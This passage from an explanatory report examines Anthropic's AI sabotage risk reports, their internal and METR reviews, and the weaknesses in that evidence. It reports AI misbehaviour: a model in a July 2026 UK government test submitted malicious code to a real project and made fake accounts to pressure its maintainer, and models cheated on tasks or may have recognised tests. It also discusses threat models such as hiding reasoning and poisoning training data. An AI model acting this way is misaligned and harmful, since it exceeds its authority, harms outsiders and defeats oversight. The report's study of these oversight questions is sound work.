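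- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone asks it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic did not think these claims were enough, so it also examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. For each route, it judged how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, monitoring and other factors. DeepMind's argument needed the model to lack only one of two abilities, while Anthropic's depends on limited abilities, acceptable goals and working safeguards together. Anthropic warns that weakening any of these could raise the risk substantially.

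Anthropic also listed the claims that its conclusion rests on, each with an observation that would cast doubt on it. One claim is that its alignment audit, a set of tests, is good enough to find dangerous goals and behaviour. Anthropic would doubt this if an audited model attempted an unexpected and egregiously misaligned action that made one of the nine routes much riskier. Stating in advance what would count against a claim makes that evidence harder to explain away.

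*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is very close to a safety case, and a footnote calls it one. The report explains that it uses the term "risk report" because it describes the existing risk without arguing that this risk met a level set beforehand. That is honest, but it doesn't tell readers how high the risk, which Anthropic considers very low, would have to be to stop a release.

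The pilot was practice for a requirement that would take effect when a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. By early 2026, Anthropic (2026) found it hard to rule out with confidence that a model had reached this threshold, and had promised a sabotage report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, version 3 of its policy introduced broader reports on all its deployed models.

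| Report | Main model | Anthropic's rating of the misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In the April report, Anthropic wrote that it would need to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low. The August report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026). A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but that Anthropic was less confident in it because the models had become too capable for its best tests.

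### The internal reviewers

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the pilot report. Samuel Bowman, the report's first-named author, said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that the team had access to all the information the authors had. It checked the facts, analysed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. The team disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. The team and Anthropic's technical staff in general could also read everything the company redacted from the public version.

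Bowman and colleagues write that working with the internal team and METR led them to revise their threat models substantially. The work also contributed to training changes meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reaches its answers. They do not accept every criticism. Because they do not separate the internal team's contribution from METR's, it is hard to tell what the internal team achieved.

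The risk reports also name the internal reviewers but not the manager they report to, so it is unclear whether the reviewers can go directly to the board, as Britain's nuclear regulator expects. Even if they can, they are employees and would not meet a strict definition of independence.

### METR's checklist

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small group at METR the full draft of the report on 20 August 2025 and a draft of the internal review soon afterwards. The group could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

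METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm each one or explain why it could not. For example, METR wanted to assume that Anthropic had never seen the model deliberately do badly on a test and had shared everything essential about the model's dangerous abilities. METR then arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to look for contradictions. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

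Another assumption was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. If it had, the model might have learned to leave such reasoning out, which would weaken any evidence based on reading what it wrote (an undermining defeater). Anthropic first answered that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report.

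The problem recurred in a different form. According to a news story on Webull, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 report that models' reasoning had accidentally leaked into the calculation of training rewards. The company estimated that this affected at least 2.7 per cent of training episodes for Mythos 5 and its sibling Fable 5, and aims to reduce the figure to below 0.1 per cent.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one lists 9 and 3, some of them new. The three significant issues that remained were all gaps in the argument:

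- Anthropic had not shown that the model would need to write down its reasoning in order to hide misaligned goals.
- It was too confident that the model had not recognised the alignment tests as tests.
- It had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

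### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the reasons

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its alignment assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks agreement with this claim as "uncertain", although it agrees that the overall risk was very low. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often the model recognised that it was being tested or how this changed its behaviour. METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, while measuring how long a task each model could complete. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its software and its way of detecting cheating.

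METR disagreed more strongly with the reasoning in a section of the February 2026 Risk Report where Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none thought the model met the threshold.

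METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in this survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at zero.

Five employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, but Anthropic followed up only on the alarming answers, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count.

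METR also questioned whether the survey supported the top claim. Even if AI cannot replace researchers, it might run all their experiments while people choose the direction, which could still speed up AI progress dangerously. Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that AI would automate AI research before those fields.

METR (2026) would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but much of it came from months of public use, so it could not have informed Anthropic's decision to release the model. METR started reviewing the sabotage report on 11 February and this section on 6 March, when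 Opus 4.6 was already in use.

### Redactions and unpublished evidence

In the pilot report, Anthropic redacted details of how it trains models and filters their data, how its models differ from one another, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets, and METR found them reasonable. One redacted item that mattered to METR's assessment was an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that this estimate existed, but METR could not verify the figure.

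The Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR thought that one of these four covered commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little harm. None of the redactions had much influence on METR's conclusions.

Evidence left out of a report entirely may be a bigger problem for readers, because they can't tell that it is missing. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and some of the answers never appeared in it. In one answer that was left out, Anthropic revealed that a sabotage test had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at sabotage than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's abilities, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes.

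### A proposal for challenge in stages

In February 2025, before any of these reports, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposed a process for challenging AI safety cases. The paper compares developers to a defence lawyer, who is supposed to be one-sided because a prosecutor argues the opposite. Under its proposal, critics would act as the prosecutor over several rounds.

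| Stage | What the proposal asks for | What Anthropic did for the 2025 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the team | Authors from varied backgrounds, including safety engineers | Named four authors, but not their fields |
| Self-challenge | Regular sessions in which the authors attack their own argument and record defeaters | Listed observations that would undermine its main claims, and asked whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence |
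| Internal challenge | Experts from the company who did not help to build the case | Review by the Alignment Stress-Testing Team |
| External challenge | Outsiders, such as testing organisations or government agencies | Review by METR |

Anthropic clearly carried out the internal and external challenges, and its list of undermining observations suggests some self-challenge. The main difference from Barrett and colleagues' proposal is the order. They want developers to revise the safety case after each round, so that outsiders examine an argument that insiders have already improved. In 2025 the internal and external reviews overlapped. METR could see what the insiders disputed, but it may have spent time on problems the insiders would have fixed anyway.

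The evidence for the proposal is thin. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review that found a missile defence system might launch by accident, and a survey in which some experts called for external checks. Their comparison with a court also has a weakness, because opposite biases cancel out only if both sides can get the facts. A prosecutor can compel people to produce evidence, but METR can only ask Anthropic for it.

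### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

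Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused the code and that AISI found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given internet access to the model, which ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. AISI stressed that these conditions did not reflect commercial use.

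#### Did it count against earlier claims?

In June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, which describes the model and its tests, to rate alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low". The incident does not refute this rating, which allows for some risk. The attack also fits poorly with the threat model in Anthropic's April report, which concerned a model that tampers with the organisation it works in. Mythos 5 instead attacked outsiders during a task that its testers had set.

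The incident is better evidence against the narrower claim that an alignment audit will reveal dangerous behaviour before release. The pilot report's list of defeaters included an unexpected and egregiously misaligned action by a model that had been through an audit. Making fake accounts to get malicious code accepted seems unexpected and egregiously misaligned, though people could dispute whether it made a catastrophe much more likely. The list applied only to models about as capable as Opus 4, but Anthropic would have trouble explaining why a more capable model should be held to a weaker test.

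#### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* discussed the incident together with earlier ones in the company's own cybersecurity testing, and did not dismiss it as a flaw in the test. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions), and planned an independent review with METR. It then assessed four other incidents, in which a misconfiguration had connected models to the internet after they had been told they were in a simulation. It planned to assess the AISI case separately.

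The regular risk reports were slower to take account of the incident. AISI reported it on 4 August, and Anthropic published its next risk report ten days later, with a higher rating for misalignment. But that report covers events only up to 15 July, as the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out, so the incident presumably did not cause the increase. Risk reports come out every three to six months, but Anthropic's policy allows updates in between, and major counter-evidence seems a good reason to publish one.

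### Who chooses the reviewers?

The obvious objection to these reviews is that Anthropic chooses the reviewers and controls what they see. For both 2026 reviews, it could also veto publication. METR accepted the veto while the process was still a pilot, but wants to limit Anthropic to redacting sensitive information. METR also needs AI companies' cooperation for this kind of work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

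Bowman says that METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the 2026 reports, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared. Anthropic also let METR publish its finding that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, which a company looking only for praise would have vetoed.

These replies are fairly convincing about METR's freedom to criticise, but less so about its access. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees in the survey. Like the US weapons laboratories' red teams, which have no budgets of their own, it relied heavily on asking questions, although it could also draw on its own tests of the models. Asking questions works well when a company makes an honest mistake, as Anthropic apparently did about its training, but it would work much less well against a company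 that wanted to mislead its reviewers.

The scope of a review also matters. METR did not examine the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months, and it revised an earlier rating in that area for the worse. METR might have missed the gap too, but no outside reviewer had been asked to examine that part of the argument.

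Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a risk report. The trust must also approve the company's choice of reviewers. This takes some control away from the managers who release the models, but only if the trustees use their power. According to thezvi, the trustees did not request a review of the August report.
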